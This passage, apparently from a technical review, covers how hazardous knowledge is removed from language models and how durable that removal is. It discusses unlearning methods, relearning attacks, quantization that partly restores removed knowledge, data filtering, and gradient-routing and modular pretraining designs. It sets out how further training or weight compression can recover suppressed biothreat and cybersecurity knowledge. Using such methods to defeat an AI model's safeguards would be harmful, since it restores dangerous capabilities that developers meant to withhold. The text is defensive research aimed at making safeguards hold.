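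The pattern also varied with the type of record. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the retraining as well as the oracle did, despite an AUC of at most 0.516. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, which had an AUC of 0.500. So a method can pass this test without precise targeting. However, broad damage to the model could explain SimNPO's resistance on phone numbers. Its MMLU score in the 7B model fell by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, while the oracle's fell by at most 1.5.

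The scattered weights make the precision test unusually hard. Because each group's weights are a random sample, every neuron and matrix contains roughly the same share of them. In a neuron with 4,000 eligible weights, about 600 would belong to the forget groups, give or take a few dozen, so no choice of neurons or modules could score much above 0.5. A method could do better only by distinguishing between neighboring weights within the same matrix. Failure on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method would miss knowledge concentrated in a few neurons. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting records in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized those records about equally well, but the main experiments used scattered weights.

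For the same reason, LACUNA does not test pruning. Training on general text also updated the forget weights, so the network uses them for other things, and deleting 15% of a network's weights at random would probably ruin it. The oracle succeeded by adjusting the forget weights rather than deleting them.

Personal records are also easier to remove than a skill, because a phone number is an arbitrary string and no other knowledge in the model depends on it. The retain set was easy too, because the researchers always used different fields for the two sets, such as license numbers to forget and email addresses to keep. They did this because some methods had trouble forgetting one person's details while keeping the same kind of detail for another.

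### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, precise localization makes removal durable, and unlearning fails because current methods change the wrong weights. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best support for this outside LACUNA in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They studied facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had learned in ordinary training, such as which sport an athlete plays. For the sports facts, they trained probes on each layer's activations and picked the feed-forward blocks in the layers where the sport first became easy to predict. Confining edits to these "fact lookup" blocks made the old answers harder to recover by rephrasing the question or by retraining on half of the edited facts. Editing blocks picked by causal tracing often did no better than editing the whole model.

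They also edited random components with the same number of parameters, a control that LACUNA lacks. But they planted no knowledge, so their study cannot show that the models store the facts in the lookup blocks. Editing those blocks might just interrupt recall of facts stored elsewhere. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that seemed to encode a concept, while disabling those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

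On the other reading, the place where a model stores something isn't necessarily where a developer should intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts either in a model's original weights or in a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Their localization score identified which set stored a fact almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981, but that set was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 of 36 cases.

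The adapter was the better place for 35 of the 36 facts. If half of the facts were in each place, as the design suggests, the agreement had to be close to 50% however well the method located them. As in Hase and colleagues' result, one place was better for nearly every fact, wherever the fact was. The choice here was also between two very different kinds of weights, so the result is weaker evidence about choosing among the neurons of an ordinary model.

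Qian and colleagues also ran a range of weight-selection methods on LACUNA's 7B model. With gradient difference, the oracle's objective, the methods' ranking depended heavily on the field, and the top two methods, which were nearly tied, swapped places when the runs were repeated with new random seeds. They conclude that localization is informative but not enough to decide which weights to update.

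The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for separate questions measures what a model says right after the intervention, while the evidence for precise localization comes mainly from attempts to bring the knowledge back. Changes almost anywhere in a model can stop it from giving an answer, but the answer may be easier to recover if the original store is intact. Researchers could test this directly with LACUNA's models by applying gradient difference to the forget weights in one copy and to an equally large random set of weights in another, matching the two copies for forgetting and general performance, and then retraining both to compare how easily the knowledge returns.

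Even if the right weights mattered, a developer would still have to find them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that finding them may not always be realistic and that ordinary models may not store memories in one place. They suggest training models to confine memorized sensitive data to chosen parameters or modules.

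## Testing whether removed knowledge stays removed

A model that scores 25% on four-choice virology questions after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Further training can show which, because hidden facts can come back even if the new training text doesn't contain them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a world in which the right answer is 1949, where someone trains a model and then unlearns this fact in the same way. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds do not differ in any way that depends on the answer. In symbols,

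I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate whether removed knowledge will stay removed from a large model, so researchers use a relearning test: they train the unlearned model further and see what returns. The simplest version retrains it on the forget set. *BLADE* (2026) includes such a test and reports that it weakens both its own unlearning method and a competing one. But this training supplies the answers, so it would also raise the score of a model that had never learned the material.

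### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid supplying the answers by splitting the facts:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining text doesn't contain the facts in the test. If the retrained model answers questions about them correctly, the information must have been in its weights before retraining. Retraining can recover it because the unlearning suppressed all the facts together, so undoing the suppression for some of them tends to undo it for the rest.

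One study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B, and allowed each to lower the model's retained abilities by at most 5%. The model had learned the targeted facts in ordinary pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, retraining on 628 facts brought accuracy on the other 157 to more than 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. For the event dates, retraining still recovered most of them even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

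Results differed for facts that the researchers had added themselves. They taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's. Guessing would give at least 25% on this measure, so the model had recovered little of what was removed. Deeb and Roger suspect that late additions to a model are superficial and easy to reverse. Tests on invented people, which are common in unlearning research, may therefore make a method look more durable than it would be on virology.

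In another experiment, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the ones meant to be kept. This would ordinarily count as selective removal, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned birthdays to 83%.

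The test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills. Programming, for example, can't be split into independent pieces, because practice on one piece improves the rest.

### The recovery fraction

Deeb and Roger's 88% is a plain ratio of accuracies, which gives credit for guessing. Subtracting the chance level corrects this:

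recovery fraction = (accuracy after retraining − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model scores 65% on four-choice questions, falls to 27% after unlearning, and reaches 57% after retraining on other facts. The plain ratio is 57/65, or 88%. The recovery fraction is (57 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 80%. The gap is much wider when little knowledge returns. A model that guesses every answer has a recovery fraction of zero but a plain ratio of 38%.

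In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the split test with newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their results for the cybersecurity questions and the recovery fraction calculated from their figures. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions. "MLP Breaking" trains the feed-forward blocks until their outputs on hazardous text no longer resemble the originals. CIR is Sondej and Yang's method of blocking weight changes that would harm other knowledge. MCU is the paper's new method.

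| Method | MMLU (originally 65.1) | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 37% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 20% |

RMU lowered the model's general knowledge by 12 points and still left nearly all of the cybersecurity knowledge recoverable. The best combination left far less of it recoverable, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues measure durability by the rise in accuracy during retraining, which MCU cut from 17.0 points to 5.7. That overstates the improvement, because the model without MCU started below chance and part of its rise was a return to chance accuracy. Measured by the recovery fraction, MCU roughly halved the amount of knowledge recovered.

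MCU rests on a finding about directions in the model's activations. Activations on hazardous text vary a great deal along a few prominent directions and only slightly along the many others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the prominent directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

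1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. MCU leaves the prominent directions out of the unlearning loss, so the training has to work on the others. When the researchers left out 32 random directions instead of the 32 most prominent ones, accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

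This is evidence for removing subspaces rather than neurons, since each of these directions can span many neurons. It also fits the RepSelect result that the prominent directions for hazardous biology are largely the same as those for harmless biology. Retraining on almost any related text would restore what the two subjects share. The results for biology are less stable, though. Leaving out two directions gave 36.7% after retraining, worse than the 29.7% without MCU, while leaving out four gave 24.3%.

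### How fast a model learns the subject for the first time

Someone can teach a model virology again even after complete removal, so a relearning test needs a baseline, and the natural one is the filtered reference model. Suppose the reference model needs 40 million tokens of virology to reach 50% on a test and the unlearned model needs 2 million. That twentyfold difference suggests that the unlearned model still had much of its old knowledge. If the two models needed about the same number of tokens, the removal would meet the standard that Shah and colleagues set for complete removal, under which restoring a capability takes about as many resources as creating it.

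*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison with facts about invented authors. Its method slowed relearning more than several older methods did, but less than retraining the model without those facts.

For hazardous biology, the best evidence comes from the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. These models resisted learning the removed knowledge even when retrained on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). According to the researchers' review of earlier work, retraining had consistently undone other safeguards within several hundred steps. When they retrained models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no focus on biology, models that had undergone circuit breaking quickly regained their biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. The articles are unlikely to have taught the answers, so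 the circuit-broken models must still have had most of that knowledge before the retraining.

The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.1% of the models' original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is small in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. This obstacle would be greater for some attackers than for others.

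A filtered model can also be a flawed reference. The stricter filter must have removed some documents about harmless biology, so the filtered model may start with less background than a well-unlearned one and relearn virology more slowly for that reason alone. A filter that misses virology documents has the opposite effect, because the reference model has already learned some of the subject from them.

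Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced both problems by filtering tokens instead of documents. For example, an article on hydroponic farming may have one sentence about foodborne illness. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just that sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

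The largest model trained with placeholders scored near chance on two medical exams and was slightly worse at biology. An unfiltered model could match its predictions on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering were more effective for larger models.

Rathi and Radford then retrained each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many times more tokens each filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model needed than a model of the same size treated with the unlearning method RMU.

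| Reference model | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Token filtering, medical tokens readable | 3 times as many |
| Token filtering, medical tokens replaced | 13 times as many |

RMU appears to have removed most of the medical knowledge when compared with document filtering, but it left a large head start in relearning it when compared with the strictest filter. The document-filtered model is the weaker standard because it probably learned some medicine from passages the filter missed. This may also explain why O'Brien and colleagues saw a much larger advantage from filtering documents, since they designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little. Filtered models to compare against are harder to obtain at the largest sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality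 among the difficulties of filtering very large datasets.

Filtering shows that a model can lack most medical knowledge and lose only a little biology, so the two are largely separable in what a model learns. It does not show where an unfiltered model stores medical knowledge, or whether the two are separable in its weights. Rathi and Radford also trained probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank with scale. This confirms that a probe can detect a subject in a model with almost no knowledge of it.

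### Compressing the weights to 4 bits

Some removals fail without any retraining. Companies and users often compress a model to 4 bits per weight before running it, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this rounding can undo unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighboring levels are at least about 0.00084 apart, but unlearning that spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights can move each one by only about 0.000002 without harming the model's other abilities, so almost every weight rounds to the value it would have had without unlearning.

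Their proposed method, MANSU, has three steps:

1. Use an attribution method to find the feed-forward blocks that contribute most to answers on the forget set. The paper puts the number at ten in one place and five in another.
2. Unlearn by changing only those blocks, and leave alone the weights that matter most for the retain set.
3. Enlarge any change that is too small to survive rounding.

The table shows the percentage of hazardous biology questions the model answered correctly before and after compression, and its MMLU score before compression. Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the forget set.

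| Method | Before compression | After compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

These results don't fully support the paper's claim of a systematic failure. The model regained five points when compressed after gradient ascent, but gradient ascent had already reduced it to guessing on MMLU, so the removal was hardly a success to begin with. Compression did not help the model recover after NPO or SimNPO. The clearest failure was in another model, Qwen-3-8B, whose accuracy on cybersecurity questions after SimNPO rose from 27.0% to 40.3% with compression. With chance subtracted, the model recovered about half its original knowledge. It therefore makes sense to test a model in the form people will use, even if the problem is less general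 than Sadhu and colleagues suggest.

MANSU kept most of the model's general knowledge, but the model still answered 39% of the hazardous questions correctly, well above chance. Its accuracy on the WMDP questions in the retain set fell from 76.3% to 52.3%, so the method damaged much of the related knowledge it was supposed to keep.

To test whether location matters, Sadhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen blocks. Accuracy on hazardous questions before compression was 50.0% with the random blocks and 43.0% with the located blocks, and MMLU scores were 47.0% and 57.3%, respectively. Choosing the located blocks therefore produced more forgetting and less damage, contrary to what Lee and colleagues found with planted knowledge. But Sadhu and colleagues report only one random choice, and others might have done better or worse. Location also does not fully explain why the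 forgetting survived compression, because accuracy fell slightly further after compression with both the random and the located blocks.

They also ran the attribution method again after unlearning and found that the original pattern had collapsed. But this check uses the same method that chose the blocks, and SimNPO, which ruined the model's general knowledge, scored even higher on it.

### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

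A model that passes every relearning test might still regain a capability while someone is using it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning is not enough to prevent misuse, because a capable model can combine its remaining knowledge with information the user supplies.

The paper's example is a model that knows about cats, tigers and zebras. It understands a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer removes "tiger". The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras and "cat" for cats, so a user can describe a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing those simpler concepts would prevent this, but the model would lose zebras as well. Dangerous knowledge built from ordinary chemistry or biology would have the same structure.

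Missing knowledge could also return from documents, from tools such as web search, or from hints in the training text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that language models can infer a fact that no training document states. In one experiment, a model used evidence scattered across many documents to identify an unnamed city as Paris. Rathi and Radford say filtering might become less effective in very large models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from examples found by a search tool.

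The risk that a model will rebuild removed knowledge by reasoning depends on the kind of knowledge. A model cannot deduce an arbitrary fact, such as the year an organization was founded, and much of expert virology consists of experimental results that nobody could have deduced. Cybersecurity knowledge is probably easier to rebuild, because a model that can program can write code, run it and learn from the result.

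O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little by supplying public facts, because a person with a search tool could find them without it. This is persuasive for single facts, but less so for a user who cannot understand the documents and needs the model to apply them. The researchers also tested whether filtered models could answer questions from a supplied passage, but the passages were abstracts of biology papers, and they had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from them. The result shows that the models can understand a passage, but leaves open whether they can turn several papers into a working plan.

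A company that runs its own model also has some control over what documents the model receives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research, so that the model's ability to use supplied documents, otherwise a weakness, would become a way to control access. They also found that filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But none of their models withstood a test that combined retraining with supplied documents.

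Rathi and Radford add that a model without stored knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more text to examine. Filtering could therefore make other safeguards more effective even if it fails to prevent the capability. This reply and the previous one apply only while the developer controls the model, not once people can download the weights.

Researchers could measure how much removed knowledge a model can rebuild. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing a known result and everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting steps and indirect routes, then asking the model to derive the result again from basic principles and permitted tools. Yang wants to test whether models can make discoveries and suggests starting with theorems and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer. The paper reports no experiments.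 Applying the same design to a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability would show how much neighboring knowledge must be removed before a model can no longer rebuild the target.

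## Training a new model to keep a capability in removable parts

Isolation begins before training, whereas pruning and unlearning start from a finished model. The developer reserves some neurons for virology and then controls which text can change which weights during training, so nobody has to search for the virology neurons afterward.

Some of the virology may still leak into the rest of the network, where it will survive the deletion of the reserved neurons. The rest of the network may also come to depend on those neurons, in which case deleting them will damage the model's other capabilities.

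### Gradient routing and absorption

In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, an error signal travels back through the network and determines how each weight changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) alters only the backward pass. It multiplies the error signal on each connection by a number α, which can differ for different text. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, no error signal passes back through it, so the weights behind it are not updated by that route.

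In one experiment with a model of 303 million parameters, researchers confined learning about the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California" to it. They call this tendency absorption, meaning that the designated part also learns from related text that nobody labeled. Absorption matters because no developer can label every hazardous document.

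Researchers tested gradient routing as a way to remove a capability by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. The forget set, a fifth of the data, was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons to the model and steered learning from selected tokens in those stories toward these neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When every story in the forget set was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the model's ability on them hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, but it also left the model worse at other stories.

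A simplified example shows why absorption might happen. Suppose a prediction is the sum f + r, where f comes from the reserved neurons and r from the rest of the network, and the correct value is 1. With a squared error, training changes f and r at the same rate, in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − f − r. If labeled text has already raised f to 0.9 while r is still 0, training on an unlabeled passage raises both equally until they supply the missing 0.1. This leaves r at 0.05, so deleting the reserved neurons lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.05. But if the reserved neurons were inactive on unlabeled text, r would have to rise to 1 by itself.

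Cloud and colleagues found some support for this account in DEMix, a rival design that sends labeled forget stories and all other text through separate feed-forward blocks. The forget block is inactive on unlabeled stories, so it can't reduce the error on them. Deleting the block removed the forest knowledge only when every forget story had a label.

Their virology test was less convincing. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage to general ability was greater. They then repaired the model with some web text and retrained it on two hazardous documents. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above on web text. Excluding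 the 20 routed tokens barely changed the 0.18 figure, so the effect extended beyond those words. But a rise of 0.18 nats typically lowers the probability of the correct token by only about a sixth, and a real attacker would retrain on more than two documents.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves some neurons and attention heads in every block and treats each piece of training text according to its label.

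| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled hazardous | The whole network is active | Gradients for all unreserved weights become zero | Reserved only |
| Labeled harmless | Reserved weights become zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| Unlabeled | The whole network is active | Normal | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

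The rule for hazardous text limits leakage. The rule for harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so it doesn't come to depend on them. The rule for unlabeled text allows absorption. Earlier gradient routing blocked the error signal at the activations, which distorted the signal reaching other weights and still let hazardous text update some shared weights. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

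For their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained realistic mistakes. The researchers treated 10% of the articles on other subjects as labeled harmless and the rest as unlabeled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

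The table shows how much training compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, as a percentage of its full training.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 93 | 33 | 62 |
| General knowledge | 110 | 115 | 95 |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the compute saved on biology went to training on other articles. By this measure, SGTM's loss of general knowledge was equivalent to about 5% of the model's training compute, though the paper gives 6% elsewhere. This loss is small for a research model but expensive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

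SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it damaged knowledge of related sciences far more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at the same level of related knowledge, including models partway through training. SGTM does better on that comparison because it removes more biology knowledge at any given level of medical and chemical knowledge. A developer choosing between finished models would still have to accept the loss of related knowledge shown in the table.

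The relearning test gives stronger evidence of removal. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and non-biology articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM therefore resisted relearning seven times as long as RMU and about as long as filtering. Part of this resistance could come from the SGTM model being weaker in general, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had left some of the knowledge easy to recover.

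### Evidence that unlabeled text goes to the right place

To measure absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled, then asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to match the SGTM model's Spanish after deletion. With 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the ordinary model would need 965,000. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.007. With filtering, leakage is always 1 by this definition, because every Spanish story that the filter misses trains the model in the ordinary way.

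Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size it stayed at or below about 0.02, even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. In a trained model, unlabeled Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than elsewhere, as absorption predicts.

Spanish is easy to isolate, though. Armstrong and colleagues found that languages are already largely separate in ordinary models, while academic subjects share most of their neurons. Almost every token in an unlabeled Spanish sentence is one the reserved neurons have learned to handle. An unlabeled passage on viral transmission is mostly ordinary biology, so the shared weights may learn more of its content, and the leakage figures do not cover that case.

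The Wikipedia model was also weak at biology before deletion, which matters if a company wants to offer the full version to vetted users. It predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because training on biology articles updated only a small set of reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues relaxed the rules by reserving more neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights. That raised the figure to 70% before deletion, but left it at 12% after deletion, compared with about 5% for filtering. A developer therefore has to give up some capability in the full version to get more thorough removal.

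### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for developers who want to offer different capabilities to different users. As they explain in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, GRAM gives each dual-use subject its own small group of extra neurons in every feed-forward block. The output of the enlarged block is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

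where h is the input, E₁ is the main block and the other terms are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the text decides which modules are on during training:

1. On general text, the main network makes the prediction and learns from it. Some of the time, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.
2. On virology text, the main network and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns, while the main network learns only some of the time.
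3. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the modules that a given user should not have.

The random activation in the first rule trains the main network to work with or without the modules. Without this random activation, turning on a module lowered performance on general text in a test on small models. When a module was on for every general batch, the main network performed badly once the modules were removed.

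The second rule is less strict than SGTM's. In the experiments on real dual-use text, the main network learned from half of the hazardous batches. This lets the subjects benefit from shared knowledge, but it also puts some hazardous knowledge into weights that remain after deletion.

### How to read a compute ratio

Loss figures are hard to compare between subjects, because a fall from 10 to 9 nats takes far less training than a fall from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio. Let L(s) be an ordinary model's loss on a subject after s training steps, and let L⁻¹ be the inverse, which gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular loss. Then

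compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology papers falls to 2.6 at step 40,000 and to 2.4 at step 100,000, when training ends. If a GRAM model has a loss of 2.6 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 40,000/100,000, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that switching off the module had achieved nothing. The ratio can exceed 1 because the researchers fit a smooth curve to L and extend it past the end of training.

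Early in training, most of the improvement on any subject comes from learning grammar and common words, which a model can learn without reading a virology paper. A ratio of 0.4 therefore does not mean that the model knows 40% of virology. The right comparison is a filtered model's ratio, which can be far above zero.

In the smallest experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories, with separate modules for four of the stories' 48 topics, including alien encounters. They compared GRAM with filtering, with LoRA adapters added to a filtered model, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. The table gives average compute ratios.

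| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models never trained on a topic still scored 0.78 on it, so GRAM's 0.77 was about as low as removal should push the score. LoRA scored lower, but its model was also worse at general stories, so the lower score isn't evidence of better removal. MaxEnt's effect almost disappeared after retraining.

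The generated stories changed as expected. In one sample, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with Samuel finding tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### From children's stories to dual-use papers

The 800-million-parameter models were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four specialized subjects. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main feed-forward block. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialized ones, so a module could not appear useful merely by learning the format.

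With the virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Multiplying the module's output by progressively smaller numbers between 1 and 0 steadily lowered that ratio and left performance on general text unchanged. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model (one with none of the four subjects and four with one each), while GRAM produced all five in one run.

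To test durability, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, going over the same text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while most of what MaxEnt had suppressed came back. The researchers describe this as a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

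These tests scored general text as a whole, so they could have missed damage to the model's knowledge of fields close to virology, such as immunology. SGTM caused this kind of damage in medicine and chemistry.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while performance on retained subjects stayed close to the ordinary model's. Filtering and LoRA showed the same trend. A plausible reason is that a larger model learns more that is specific to virology, so it loses more when a developer withholds the subject.

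That trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but the danger depends on what the model can do in absolute terms. The *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* blog post points out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects. The 5-billion-parameter model used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as the smallest, so a ratio of 0.5 at the larger size would represent far more ability than a ratio of 0.8 at the smaller.

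The apparent gain in durability needs a similar correction, because some of it must come from larger models getting less retraining relative to their original training. Every model was retrained on the same half-million tokens. That was equal to about 20% of the virology text that the ordinary version of the smallest model read in training, but only about 0.2% for the largest.

The researchers also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's score on retained virology jumped at 5 billion parameters because they had changed how they combined small batches into one update without readjusting how often the model saw the specialized text. They mark their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. At 200 million parameters, the same change raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged. So a detail of the training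 code can determine whether a module learns its subject well, even when removal works either way.

### Missing labels and combinations of modules

All the GRAM results so far assume correct labels. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. They treated the unlabeled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, while for GRAM they trained on it with every module turned on and updated all the weights. They also made GRAM's modules much smaller, because the original design did not perform well in this setting.

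After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 versus 0.99. The result on hazardous subjects is the clearest advantage of the routing methods over filtering. Absorption is the likely explanation, though Roland and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

Half of the labels were missing at random, which made the test easier than real use. Classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as papers in an uncommon language or instructions that avoid technical terms. When labels are missing at random, plenty of labeled text still resembles the unlabeled text, and absorption depends on that resemblance. If a classifier missed every document that described a method in everyday words, the virology module might never learn to handle such documents, and the main network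 would learn from them instead. SGTM's Wikipedia test did involve a classifier's real mistakes, but the same classifier also labeled the test articles, so any biology it consistently misclassified would not have counted as biology in the results.

Developers can also combine GRAM's modules. Turning each of four modules on or off gives 16 versions of a model, and filtering would need 16 training runs to match them. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, even though it had never been trained with all four on together. When all four LoRA adapters were active, they interfered with one another and performance fell in every subject.

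### Why LoRA adapters did about as well

In the main 800-million-parameter test, the simpler LoRA method roughly equaled GRAM. The researchers first trained a model on general text alone and froze it. For each subject, they then trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on that subject's papers mixed with general text. Deleting an adapter exactly restores the frozen model, which was never trained on the hazardous papers. By design, then, removal with LoRA is as good as filtering the training data, if the labels are right. How much an adapter can learn remains an open question.

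The LoRA adapter did not have to learn much in this experiment. It had as many parameters as a GRAM module and was trained for a single pass on only 40 million tokens per subject. The paper acknowledges that these conditions favor LoRA and that adapters may fall behind with longer training on more data.

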